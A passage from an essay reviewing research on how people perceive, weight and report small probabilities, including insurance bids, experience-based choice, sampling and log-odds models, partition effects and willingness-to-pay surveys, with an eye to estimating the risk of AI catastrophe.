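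| Ratio of the 10% weight to the 0.1% weight | 13 | 20 | 6 | 6 |

The curves agree fairly well at 10 percent. At 0.1 percent the highest weight is about four times the lowest, and at one in a million it is more than fifty times the lowest. All the curves compress the range, so it seems safe to say that choices respond less than proportionally to small stated chances, but these data don't establish how much less. Part of the disagreement also comes from the assumed value of money. Gonzalez and Wu estimated an exponent of about 0.49 for their median data, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 0.88. The median student would accept $10 in place of a 1 percent chance of $200, which implies a weight of 0.07 with the higher exponent and 0.23 with the lower one.

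The slope does not measure resolution. A person who values a 1 percent chance at exactly $10 and a 10 percent chance at exactly $20 every time she is asked has a very flat curve, but she can tell the two chances apart perfectly.

### Some people ignore small risks and others pay far too much

These curves are smooth and describe a typical person, but there may be no typical response to probabilities near zero. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted", and they declined to say which would happen in a given case.

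McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, found both reactions in the same experiment. Participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4, with the probability of the loss ranging from 1 to 90 percent. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest. At 1 percent, where the expected loss was 4 cents, the bids formed two peaks, because some people bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents.

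The two peaks appeared again in a second experiment, which raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1 percent. They persisted over 50 rounds, which suggests that they weren't just a result of people giving little thought to 4 cents or lacking practice.

A curve fitted to average responses can misrepresent how individuals treat low probabilities. Suppose half of a group bids nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $40, as if the chance were zero, and the other half bids $2, as if it were 5 percent. The average bid is $1, which is two and a half times the expected loss. An economist who fitted a curve to the averages would conclude that people moderately overweight a 1 percent chance, which is true of no one in the group.

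The same thing could easily happen with a feeling about AI catastrophe. If a person either dismisses a small risk or takes it very seriously, she has only two reactions for a whole range of probabilities, and which one she has may depend on her mood or on whom she talked to last. The bids don't show that one person's reaction changes in this way, since the two peaks come from different people. The peaks persisted over 50 rounds, which suggests that many people stayed in one camp, though the distribution could have stayed the same while individuals switched.

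Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, repeated the exercise with much smaller probabilities and large sums of money. Again, many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Some participants learned the exact probability of the loss, while others were left unsure of it. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more.

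When the ambiguous probability rose by a factor of 1,000, ten times the ratio between 10 and 0.1 percent, the amounts people would pay hardly changed. An ambiguous chance is also much closer to the AI case than a lottery with printed odds, so this may be the most discouraging result in the literature on gambles for anyone who relies on a sense of small risks. But the study measured payments, and Schade and colleagues found that these depended much more on worry than on people's subjective probabilities. A participant could have thought one loss far more likely than another and paid the same to avoid each, because both worried her equally.

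### Learning a chance by experience

In all these experiments, someone described the risk to the participants. Outside the laboratory, people often learn how likely something is by seeing how often it happens, and then they seem to make the opposite mistake.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave six choices between gambles to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read the probabilities, and the other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each click on a button drew one outcome from the gamble behind it, and these students could click as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money.

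The rarest outcome in the study was winning 32 points, which had a 2.5 percent chance. Students could choose this gamble or a 25 percent chance of winning 3 points. Of those who read the probabilities, 64 percent chose the 32-point gamble, compared with 12 percent of those who learned the probabilities by clicking. In another problem, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or risk a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the probabilities, 36 percent took the risk, compared with 72 percent of those who clicked.

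Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this explains some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccination. A parent reads that one child in 1,000 develops a high fever after a certain vaccine and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. A doctor knows the same figures but has also vaccinated many children and has hardly ever seen either reaction.

Much of the explanation is that the students drew small samples. The median student clicked only 15 times per problem, about seven times on each button. In the problem with a 10 percent chance of winning 32 points, 18 of the 25 students in the experience group never saw the 32. Across all the problems, 78 percent of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. Small samples tend to underrepresent rare outcomes. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent outcome, about 392 will see it less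 than twice and only about 323 will see it more than twice.

How often students happened to see the rare outcome also affected their choices. When that outcome was a prize, 23 percent of those who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble offering it, compared with 58 percent of those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's 2006 objection that people who never see an event have every reason to think it rarer than it is. If they are right, the clicking students were responding sensibly to a sample in which a 10 percent chance looked like zero, rather than giving that chance a low weight. Barron and Ursino argue that underweighting goes beyond this sampling error.

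The largest review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. It found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between people's choices in described and experienced gambles. But some gap remained when sampling error was practically absent, and its size depended heavily on the type of problem. When people chose between a risky option and a safe one, there were also signs that they weighted probabilities differently in described and experienced gambles.

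For probabilities of 1 percent and below, the sampling problem outweighs almost every other factor. In seven draws, a 10 percent outcome fails to appear about 48 percent of the time, a 1 percent outcome 93 percent of the time, and a 0.1 percent outcome 99.3 percent of the time. Someone who has seen seven uneventful draws therefore has almost no basis for telling a 1 percent probability from a 0.1 percent one. It takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a 0.1 percent outcome at least once.

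People have years of experience with AI systems that did not cause extinction, and have also read descriptions of how AI could cause it, often with a percentage attached. If the laboratory findings carry over, people tend to ignore the risk when they rely on their experience and overweight it when they rely on the descriptions. Two people with the same information could therefore react very differently.

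### A weight is not a belief

A basic objection to using any of this as evidence about credence is that the weights are not measures of belief, as Kahneman and Tversky themselves warned in 1979. A student who would accept no less than $10 for a 1 percent chance of $200 does not think she has a 7 percent chance of winning. The screen shows 1 percent, and she would say 1 percent if asked. Hertwig and colleagues likewise treat a weight as an outcome's impact on a decision, which researchers infer from choices without asking anyone how likely the outcome is.

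She may have other reasons for wanting $10, such as enjoying the prospect of winning. Someone who pays too much for insurance may be buying relief from worry, as the results of Schade and colleagues suggest. Neither of them needs to have confused one probability with another, so people can choose as if small probabilities were closer together than they believe them to be.

This objection seems right against the strongest claims people might make from the weighting curve. A thirteenfold range of weights does not imply that people can only grade their beliefs over a thirteenfold range.

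The experiments could still be relevant if the weight people give a stated chance partly reflects how that chance feels. Suppose someone reacts in nearly the same way to "0.1 percent" and "1 percent". When she later tries to match a number to that reaction, both fit about equally well. On this view, the lottery studies measure how people go from a number to a feeling, and a person who reports a gut probability has to go from a feeling to a number. That is plausible, but it needs evidence that the weight comes from the feeling, which choices alone can't provide.

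People making choices about real catastrophes may also compress probabilities twice, once when they form a belief and again when they act on it. The person described earlier estimates true risks of 10 and 0.1 percent at about 21 and 2.5 percent. If her choices then follow Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, those estimates get weights of about 0.27 and 0.09, so a hundredfold difference in risk becomes about a threefold difference in influence on her choices. An economist who saw only her choices would underestimate how well her beliefs distinguish the two risks.

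### The same pattern without any risk

A more recent dispute is over whether the curve has anything to do with probability. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value both lotteries and what he calls their deterministic mirrors. In an example from the blog Data Colada, a lottery offers a 10 percent chance of $25, and its mirror pays 10 percent of $25 for certain. The mirror is worth exactly $2.50 and carries no risk to like or dislike, so anyone who values it at $4 has made a mistake.

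People valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries, paying too much when the percentage was small and too little when it was large, often to the same degree. The people who did this most with mirrors also tended to do it most with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour economists attribute to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

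If he is right, the weighting curve mostly reflects errors in multiplication. The curve would then be less worrying for someone stating a probability of catastrophe, since she doesn't have to multiply that probability by anything, but it would still be worrying for anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Critics soon questioned whether the participants had understood the task. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, found that 75 percent of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions, and that the similarity between lotteries and mirrors came from this group. These participants also violated dominance, meaning they preferred a plainly worse option, five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. An example is valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 20 percent chance of $25. George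 Wu, who worked on the 1999 study with Gonzalez, is one of the critics.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argued that the pattern seems to disappear from the mirrors only if one excludes everyone who made even one error and then looks at the median. He still found it in the mean among people who made no errors, and confirmed it with statistical tests that assume no particular shape for the data. He considers the median a poor summary of these answers.

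Both sides can be right about the numbers. If most of the careful participants value a mirror correctly and a minority overvalue it a lot, the median shows no bias but the mean does. The two sides then disagree about whether the minority's answers reveal something general about how people handle complicated options. The quarter of the sample left after exclusions is a small and unusual group from which to decide that, and the excluded people may be fairly representative of the public, who also have to interpret small percentages without first passing a comprehension test. The critique counts heavily against the claim that lotteries and mirrors are equivalent, and less against the weaker claim that confusion contributes to the usual curve.

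Oprea's conclusion also doesn't follow from his finding alone. People could misjudge mirrors because they distort "10 percent" in the same way whether it is a chance or a share. In that case, probability weighting would be real and would also apply to other proportions. Economists were still arguing in 2026 about how to tell a mistaken choice from an unusual preference, and different methods lead to conflicting conclusions about the same gambles.

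The curve would be more relevant to questions about belief if it came from a general distortion of proportions than if it came from bad multiplication, because such a distortion would affect how people take in a number before they choose anything. The experiments with mirrors can't distinguish these explanations as long as every participant has to state a price. That would require asking people to judge the percentages themselves, with no money attached.

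## Models of why small probabilities are compressed

People compress small probabilities both when they estimate rare events and when they choose between gambles, but these results do not show why. People may never register the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent, or they may register it but fail to express it in their answers, in which case a better question might elicit it. Psychologists and economists have proposed four main mechanisms. They tested these mostly on probabilities well above 1 percent, so the predictions for 0.1 percent are extrapolations.

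### Counting remembered or imagined cases

According to sampling models, a person judges a probability by bringing several cases to mind and counting how many contain the event. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) gives the example of a visitor to a fair who wonders whether she can knock down a coconut with one throw. She might remember earlier throws or picture new ones, and count the successes.

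Suppose someone brings ten cases to mind. If the event occurs in 10 percent of the cases she could think of, there is about a 35 percent chance that none of the ten will include it. That chance rises to 90 percent if the event occurs in 1 percent of cases, and to 99 percent if it occurs in 0.1 percent. The two rarer events therefore nearly always look the same to her.

If she took the count at face value, she would call both of them impossible. People don't usually reason this way, since someone who has lost every lottery she ever entered still thinks she could win. Zhu and colleagues propose that people combine the count with a vague prior expectation about probabilities in general. This has the same effect as adding β imaginary hits and β imaginary misses to the sample. With N cases and an event that comes to mind with probability p, the average estimate is

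(Np + β) / (N + 2β)

When β is 1, the person starts by treating every probability as equally likely. With ten cases, her average estimates for events with probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent are then about 8.4, 9.2 and 16.7 percent.

She would never give 9.2 percent as an estimate herself, because ten misses give 1/12, or 8.3 percent, and a single hit gives 16.7 percent. The averages for the two rarer events differ only because of an occasional hit. If she drew ten cases for each of two events, picked the one with more hits as the more likely, and guessed when they tied, she would order 10 and 1 percent correctly 79 percent of the time. For 1 and 0.1 percent she would be right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. To reach 78 percent on that pair she would need 100 cases for each event, and to reach 95 percent about 330.

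People seem to use far fewer cases. In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues asked people the same questions three times and estimated the number of cases from how much their answers varied. The estimates ranged from about three to seven across four experiments. Zhu and colleagues had earlier used another method and found medians of 10 and 48, but that method badly overestimated the number of cases when Sundh and colleagues tested both on simulated participants.

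One of these experiments is unusually relevant to AI catastrophe because its 111 participants judged one-off future events, such as an early general election in the United Kingdom. The model fit best with about 6.4 imagined cases and a β of 0.29. With those values, a person who imagines no hits would estimate about 4 percent, and one who imagines a single hit would estimate about 18 percent.

Yet people do say "1 percent" about AI, and Sundh and colleagues acknowledge that participants sometimes give answers the model rules out. Changing the prior is one way to fit such answers. In five experiments with dice, Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024) found that estimates leaned towards low numbers instead of towards one half, and a lopsided prior could capture part of this pattern. Suppose a person adds 0.1 imaginary hits and 1.9 imaginary misses to her ten cases. If all ten are misses, her estimate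 is now 0.8 percent instead of 8.3 percent. But she would still give the same 0.8 percent nearly every time for both a 1 percent and a 0.1 percent event, and the figure would come almost entirely from her prior.

Random sampling also can't explain how people rank very rare events. Most students ordered vitamin poisoning and botulism correctly, although even 10,000 randomly chosen Americans would almost certainly have included no victim of either. People must search their memories more selectively, and *Memory and Probability* models this kind of search. Someone who thinks about deaths from floods may instead recall accidental drownings, or floods that people survived, and these memories interfere with recalling flood deaths. An event that meets less interference than its alternatives comes to mind too often, which raises its estimate. Selective recall gets rare events into the sample, but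 it also makes the number of recalled cases a less reliable measure of how common those events are.

Extinction by AI has never happened, so people can only draw on imagined cases, which makes the problem worse. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that extreme events come to mind disproportionately often because considering them is a sensible use of limited time and attention. Someone who imagines ten futures, one of them a vivid AI takeover, would estimate the probability of takeover at 16.7 percent. If she has read several takeover stories, she may have imagined one only because she remembers them.

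### An internal scale with limited room

A person's rough internal scale for probabilities could also end before it reaches the small ones. *The Bounded Rationality of Probability Distortion* (Zhang, Ren and Maloney, 2019) develops this idea in its bounded log-odds model. Zhang and Maloney had earlier found that straight lines in log-odds were a good fit to 20 datasets from 12 studies of probability, relative frequency and confidence, but no theory explained why. The newer model offers an explanation.

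The bounded log-odds model first converts a probability into log-odds. It then sets any value below a lower bound or above an upper bound to that bound. It rescales the remaining range to fit an internal scale of fixed length and adds random noise to each position on that scale. The model also pulls each value towards an anchor, but the pull is weaker for probabilities near 0 and 1, so it affects small probabilities less than the bounds do.

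Suppose the internal scale is six units long and the noise has a standard deviation of one unit. Leaving out the anchor, the chance of ordering two probabilities correctly depends heavily on which range the scale covers:

| Range covered, in log-odds | Range covered, as probabilities | 10% and 1% in the right order | 1% and 0.1% in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 4 | 1.8% to 98.2% | 83% | 50% |
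| −8 to 8 | 0.03% to 99.97% | 74% | 73% |
| −8 to −2 | 0.03% to 11.9% | 96% | 95% |

With the range from −4 to 4, both 0.1 percent and 1 percent lie below the lower bound, so they produce the same signal. When the signals are converted back into probabilities, the estimates for 0.1, 1 and 10 percent are about 4.7, 4.7 and 16 percent. With the range from −8 to 8, the estimates are about 7, 15 and 30 percent, which are further from the true probabilities but all different from one another.

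The range can apparently change with the task. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same participants overestimated small probabilities in some conditions and underestimated them in others, even when the conditions alternated at random. They argue that, within the limits of the scale, people adopt the distortion that preserves the most information. Medical Xpress (2020) quoted Maloney comparing the brain to a "variable magnification microscope". He suggested that someone thinking about causes of death could zoom in on a narrow range of very small probabilities, where small differences matter.

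That idea offers hope to anyone who wants to distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent by feel, but Maloney offered it as an illustration, and the experiment wasn't about causes of death. People also need some idea of which range of probabilities to focus on. A participant who sees hundreds of displays of dots soon learns which proportions to expect. Someone wondering about AI catastrophe has no such series, so she can't learn from experience whether to focus on probabilities around 10 percent or around 0.01 percent.

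Focusing on a narrow range of probabilities also has a drawback, because how large a risk seems then depends on what it is compared with. A 1 percent risk may seem large next to the risk of death by lightning and small next to the risk of a recession. Comparing AI catastrophe only with rare events could therefore help people rank it more precisely but still leave them unsure what probability to give it.

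### Doubt and the pull of a default

Some people answer "50 percent" when they have no idea. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, build a model on a milder version of this habit. Cognitive uncertainty is a person's doubt about whether she has found the best choice or answer. When she has such doubts, she moves part of the way towards a default. A simple way to write this is

answer = (1 − c)p + cd

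where p is the probability she would otherwise give, d is the default and c is the weight she puts on it.

If a person gives a default of 50 percent a weight of 10 percent, she reports beliefs of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as about 5.1, 5.9 and 14 percent. If doubt raises the weight to 30 percent, she reports about 15.1, 15.7 and 22 percent. Two people who both believe the risk is 1 percent could therefore report about 6 and 16 percent only because one trusts her judgment less. On this model, a confused public should report higher risks of AI extinction than a confident one with the same underlying beliefs.

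Enke and Graeber tested the idea in experiments on risky choices, belief formation and forecasts of economic variables. People who reported more cognitive uncertainty responded less to differences in probability and gave answers closer to an intermediate value. Making the problems more complex had the same effect. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because people who doubt their answers may differ from others in many other ways.

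In an article for general readers, Enke and Graeber illustrate the default with a story about Barack Obama. In 2011, intelligence officers gave him probabilities from 30 to 95 percent that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, and he replied that it was a coin flip. The default need not be one half, though. In slides on the model, Graeber claims a default of one half only for unfamiliar contexts, where ignorance is supposed to push people towards even odds. Extinction by AI is unfamiliar, but someone who regards humanity's survival as normal may have a default close to zero, in which case doubt would lower her answer.

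The wording of a question can also set the default probability. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among the outcomes the question lists. Fox and Clemen call this split an ignorance prior and suggest that people start from it and adjust too little. The resulting bias is called partition dependence because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities.

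A yes-or-no question about extinction has two outcomes and so pulls answers towards one half. A list of ten possible outcomes for AI, with extinction as one of them, pulls the answer for extinction towards one tenth. If the default always gets a weight of 10 percent, the model predicts these answers:

| Outcomes listed | Default | Answer when p is 0.1% | Answer when p is 1% | Answer when p is 10% |
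|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.19% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

The answers for 1 and 0.1 percent differ by about 0.8 percentage points in every row, but their ratio grows from about 1.2 with two outcomes to more than 5 with a hundred. Listing more outcomes therefore makes the answers look further apart to a reader who thinks in factors of ten, even though the person's beliefs are the same.

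People's tendency to split probability equally among the listed scenarios also gives the researcher a lot of control over the result. The researcher can lower the estimate of extinction by splitting survival into many scenarios, or raise it by splitting extinction instead. Asking for a range doesn't avoid the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people who gave lower and upper probabilities also leaned towards an equal split.

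### None, low or high

People may not think about small risks in numbers. According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, people form two representations of information in parallel, a verbatim one of the exact words or numbers and a "gist" of their essential meaning. They rely heavily on the gist, and the simplest gists are categories. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* treats zero and non-zero outcomes as different in kind, because zero means that something is absent and non-zero means that it is present.

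*A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions* applies the theory to flu vaccines. Respondents could rate the overall risks of getting a vaccine only as "none", "low", "medium" or "high". If people do store a risk as "essentially none", a percentage scale requires more detail than they have, although many survey designers would consider the four verbal options too vague.

On this theory, the gist of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe might be "low" or "medium", the gist of a 1 percent chance "low", and the gist of a 0.1 percent chance "low" or "essentially none". Two risks in the same category would feel alike, but a slight change in wording could move one into another category and make it feel completely different. That would explain why bids for insurance against a 1 percent loss formed two peaks, one at zero and one far above the expected loss. But the theory doesn't give numerical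 boundaries for the categories, so it could fit almost any finding about 1 and 0.1 percent.

The best-known tests of fuzzy-trace theory use much larger probabilities. Participants choose between saving some people for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone or no one. The gist of this choice is "some saved" against "some or none saved", which favours the certain option. When the same choice is described in terms of deaths, the gist becomes "some die" against "some or none die", which favours the gamble. Fuzzy-trace theorists predicted that this reversal, known as a framing effect, would vanish if the description of the gamble left out the zero outcome and grow if it left out the non-zero one.

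*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, a replication and extension of a 2024 study by DeKay and Dou, found that the reversal still occurs when the descriptions are complete, so framing effects don't depend on gaps in them. Participants may also guess at whatever a description omits, which makes the tests with missing outcomes less decisive evidence for gist. Even if those tests clearly supported gist, they would show only that people care about the difference between some and none, not that they can't tell one small chance from another.

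### Experiments that separate the models

Average answers can't show which model is right. The Bayesian sampler with ten cases and a β of 1 gives exactly the same averages as a person who puts a weight of one sixth on a default of 50 percent. In a third model, probability theory plus noise, people count cases without any prior but misremember some hits as misses and some misses as hits. With an error rate of one in twelve, this model also gives the same averages of 8.4, 9.2 and 16.7 percent.

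Zhu and colleagues first tried to distinguish the sampler model from the misremembering model by asking about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. If people misremember cases, certain combinations of their answers should cancel out to zero, but if they use a prior, those combinations should differ from zero when the two kinds of weather are closely related. In an experiment with 59 students, seven of eight combinations differed from zero, all in the direction the sampler predicts. A second experiment, with 84 students and more loosely related weather, could not distinguish the models this way.

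Sundh and colleagues looked at how much repeated answers vary. If an event never occurs in any case a person might draw, but she sometimes misremembers a miss as a hit, her answers will rise above zero and vary from one occasion to the next. If she uses a prior instead, her answers will also rise above zero but stay the same, because every sample contains only misses. In all four experiments, answers varied less near the ends of the scale than misremembering would produce, as expected if people use a prior. This is good evidence that people adjust their answers after counting. A person who gives the same small number every time may therefore only be repeating her prior.

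Bedi (2025), in *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions*, argues that people estimate noisy quantities within fixed limits, which pushes their estimates away from those limits. In experiments, adding a boundary at 50 percent split the usual distortion curve in two and shifted the same people's lottery valuations by about 15 percent. People's answers also varied less near a boundary, which Bedi says the bounded log-odds and cognitive uncertainty models can't explain. Sampling models predict this drop in variability at 0 and 100 percent, because samples of very rare or very common events nearly always look alike, but they don't obviously predict it at a new boundary in the middle.

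*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* concludes that people may overestimate small probabilities because they encode them more precisely than mid-range ones. Suppose a person's internal signal is equally noisy at every point on a log-odds scale, and on one occasion it fits 0.1, 1 and 10 percent equally well. Their average is 3.7 percent, well above the middle value of 1 percent. If she reports the average, which minimises her expected squared error, she will overestimate most small risks even though her signal isn't biased.

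The paper tests this account without assuming a particular scale, such as log-odds. Precision was highest near 0 and 100 percent in dot displays with 86 people, in lottery prices from 75 people, and in about 187,000 choices between gambles by 153 people. In the dot displays, answers also varied less around 50 percent than on either side of it. Bounded log-odds and a simple sampler both predict the most variation in the middle, so this result counts against both models for judgments of this kind.

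In a further experiment, 26 people estimated the proportion of dots in a series of displays, and two proportions came up especially often. Their estimates drifted towards both common values, as if they had learned to expect them. The bounded log-odds model couldn't reproduce this pattern because it has only one anchor. The precision of the underlying signal still peaked near 0 and 100 percent. In this task at least, people adapted by changing their expectations, not by changing which proportions they encoded most precisely.

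The fitted curves are too coarse to show that people have an excellent sense of very small probabilities. They use 200 points to cover the range from 0 to 100 percent, so neighbouring points are about half a percentage point apart and can't separate 0.1 percent from 0.4 percent. The participants were also looking at dots or reading stated odds, and a person judging the probability of AI catastrophe has nothing like that to encode.

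### What a better question could recover

The models differ on how much a researcher could gain by asking differently. If a person recalls or imagines ten cases and the event occurs in none of them, no rewording of the question will reveal whether its probability is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, because her sample doesn't contain that information. The researcher could ask her repeatedly and average the answers. Thirty independent samples of ten would amount to 300 cases, but Zhu and colleagues expect cases from memory or imagination to be strongly related, so thirty answers would probably be worth far fewer.

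Breaking the event into steps should help the sampler more. Suppose a 0.1 percent catastrophe requires three steps, each with a 10 percent chance given the ones before. A person who imagines ten cases for each step estimates each at 16.7 percent on average, and the product is about 0.46 percent. For a 1 percent catastrophe with two such steps, the product is about 2.8 percent. Both estimates are too high, but they differ by a factor of six, whereas her direct estimates of the two catastrophes, 8.4 and 9.2 percent, would hardly differ. This works only if she can imagine each step as well as she would any other event. She would also estimate a step that is certain to happen at 91.7 percent, so each needless step would lower her total by about 8 percent.

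If the bounded log-odds model is right, asking a person about the risk of AI catastrophe alongside other rare events would remedy the compression by leading her to adopt a range that covers small probabilities. Her answers would then show differences between probabilities that had fallen below the lower bound, provided that her evidence distinguished them.

A default loses less information in principle, because it shifts every answer but keeps different answers distinct. Anyone who knew the default's weight could recover the original probability, but they would need to know the weight very precisely. With a default of 50 percent, an answer of 5.9 percent corresponds to an original probability of 1 percent if the weight is 10 percent, and about 0.1 percent if the weight is 11.6 percent.

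Asking the same question with two different partitions lets us estimate the weight a person gives to the default of equal probabilities. Suppose she answers 5.9 percent when the question lists two outcomes and 1.9 percent when it lists ten. The default fell by 40 points, from 50 percent to 10, and her answer fell by 4, so the weight is 10 percent and her own probability is 1 percent. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) develops a more elaborate correction for surveys of experts, which also adjusts for the pull of a person's earlier answers. The two-question version fails if people round. Someone whose own probability is 0.1 percent would answer 5.09 and 1.09 percent, and if she rounded these to 5 and 1, the correction would give a probability of zero.

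Under fuzzy-trace theory, the original probability seems easiest to recover, because people keep a verbatim representation of it alongside the gist. A participant who has read that a lottery offers a 0.1 percent chance may treat it as "almost none" and still be able to repeat the figure. With AI catastrophe, the figure she remembers is probably something she read. Asking her to recall it would produce a precise answer, but the precision would come from whoever made the original estimate.

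## Surveys of what people would pay to reduce a small risk

A government deciding whether to require safer cars or cleaner air needs to know roughly how much the public values a small cut in risk. Economists often estimate this with contingent valuation surveys, which describe a benefit and ask people what they would pay for it. Many of these surveys concern small changes in the chance of dying, so they also test whether people respond to the size of a small probability.

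### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known failure in this field involved numbers of birds. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon expected officials to use contingent valuation to price the damage, and it paid for research into the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked 1,205 shoppers at two Georgia malls what their households would pay for wire-net covers to keep migrating waterfowl out of oil ponds. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

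*Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson 1997) reports average answers of $80, $78 and $88, with a median of $25 in all three groups. The first group therefore offered about 4 cents a bird and the third about a twentieth of a cent. This is scope insensitivity, a response that changes too little when the size of the thing judged changes a lot.

The result is a little weaker than its fame suggests. The questionnaires also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone who thought about the percentages saw little difference between them. The psychologists David Schkade and John Payne put the same questions to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. Carson reanalysed their data and found that payments did rise with the number of birds, but his fitted line implies only about twice the payment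 for a hundred times as many birds. Even Carson, who defends contingent valuation, counts the original mall study as evidence of insensitivity.

Exaggeration has been a problem in this debate from the start. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who first raised the issue in 1984, later said that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. Carson checked Kahneman's graph and found a difference of about 50 percent, which is still small for so many more lakes.

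It is also hard to say how much more 200,000 birds should be worth, because someone might care whether a species survives but hardly care how many birds there are. Economists have a much firmer prediction about what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death.

### Why twice the cut should bring nearly twice the payment

James Hammitt, an economist at Harvard, sets out the prediction in an essay in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000). Suppose a woman with income w has a probability p of dying this year. In the standard model, she tries to maximise

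(1 − p) × a(w) + p × d(w)

where a(w) is the value of her income to her if she lives and d(w) is its value if she dies, for example as a bequest. The most she would pay for a lower p is the amount that leaves this total unchanged. For a small cut, that payment is very nearly the size of the cut multiplied by a fixed rate, which economists call the value per statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to cut their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so their rate is $5 million.

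The rate falls slightly as she buys more safety, because she has less money left and because money matters a little more to someone who is more likely to be alive to spend it. Hammitt calculates this effect for a person with an income of $40,000, a 28 in 10,000 chance of dying within the year and a rate of $5 million. She would pay between $494 and $500 to cut her risk by 1 in 10,000, and between $975 and $1,000 to cut it by 2 in 10,000. She should therefore pay at least 1.95 times as much for the larger cut as for the smaller one.

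This holds only while the payments are a small part of her income. At the same rate, she would have to pay $5,000 for a cut of 0.1 percentage points, $50,000 for 1 point and $500,000 for 10 points, and she doesn't have $500,000. If a researcher asked people to pay to remove a 0.1, 1 or 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the payments would level off even among people who felt the differences perfectly. Proportionality is a fair test only for much smaller cuts, such as a few in 10,000.

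### Payments that barely rise

In 1999 Hammitt and John Graham reviewed every contingent valuation study they could find since 1980 that asked people to value a numerically specified cut in a health risk. They found 25, of which only 14 reported how payments varied with the size of the cut. In 11 of those 14, people offered significantly more for a larger cut, which is all that economists require for a survey to pass a scope test. All 14 fell far short of a stricter test, which requires payments to rise in proportion to the size of the cut.

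Researchers can run either test in two ways. In separate evaluation, different people judge different risk reductions, and each person sees only one. In joint evaluation, the same person judges both. Joint evaluation should be easier, because respondents can see which reduction is larger and adjust their answers.

Even so, many people don't adjust what they would pay to the size of the reduction. In a 1985 British survey, respondents imagined a foreign bus trip with an 8 in 100,000 risk of death and said how much extra they would pay for a safer bus. On average, they offered £137 to cut the risk by 4 in 100,000 and £155 to cut it by 7 in 100,000, which is 13 percent more for a cut 75 percent larger. Forty-two percent gave the same figure for both cuts, and 8 percent would have paid more for the smaller one.

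Joint evaluation doesn't reliably help with other goods either. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) compared joint and separate evaluation for several endangered species. Separate groups offered more for the larger set of species, but people who valued both sets didn't offer more for the larger one, which surprised the researchers.

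Hammitt and Graham also ran their own telephone surveys, using both kinds of comparison, and again found that payments responded too little to probability. Alan Krupnick and colleagues summarise some of the results in the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999). Doubling the reduction in risk from an air bag raised payments by only 23 percent. When the starting risk was higher, a reduction one and a half times as large raised payments by 6 percent.

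About a third of respondents (32 percent) did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. Such people might have a good sense of how likely things are and still respond to these figures almost at random. To help respondents, Hammitt and Graham translated probabilities into minutes out of a year, so that a yearly risk of 20 in 100,000 became 105 minutes, but this did not make the amounts respondents would pay more sensitive to the size of the risk reduction.

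### Ladders and dots

Visual aids worked better than describing risks in minutes. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, tested three such aids in a national telephone survey of Americans. Respondents considered a side-impact air bag that would lower the yearly chance of dying in a car crash to 1.5 in 10,000. Some had a starting risk of 2.0 in 10,000 and others 2.5 in 10,000, so the second group valued a reduction twice as large.

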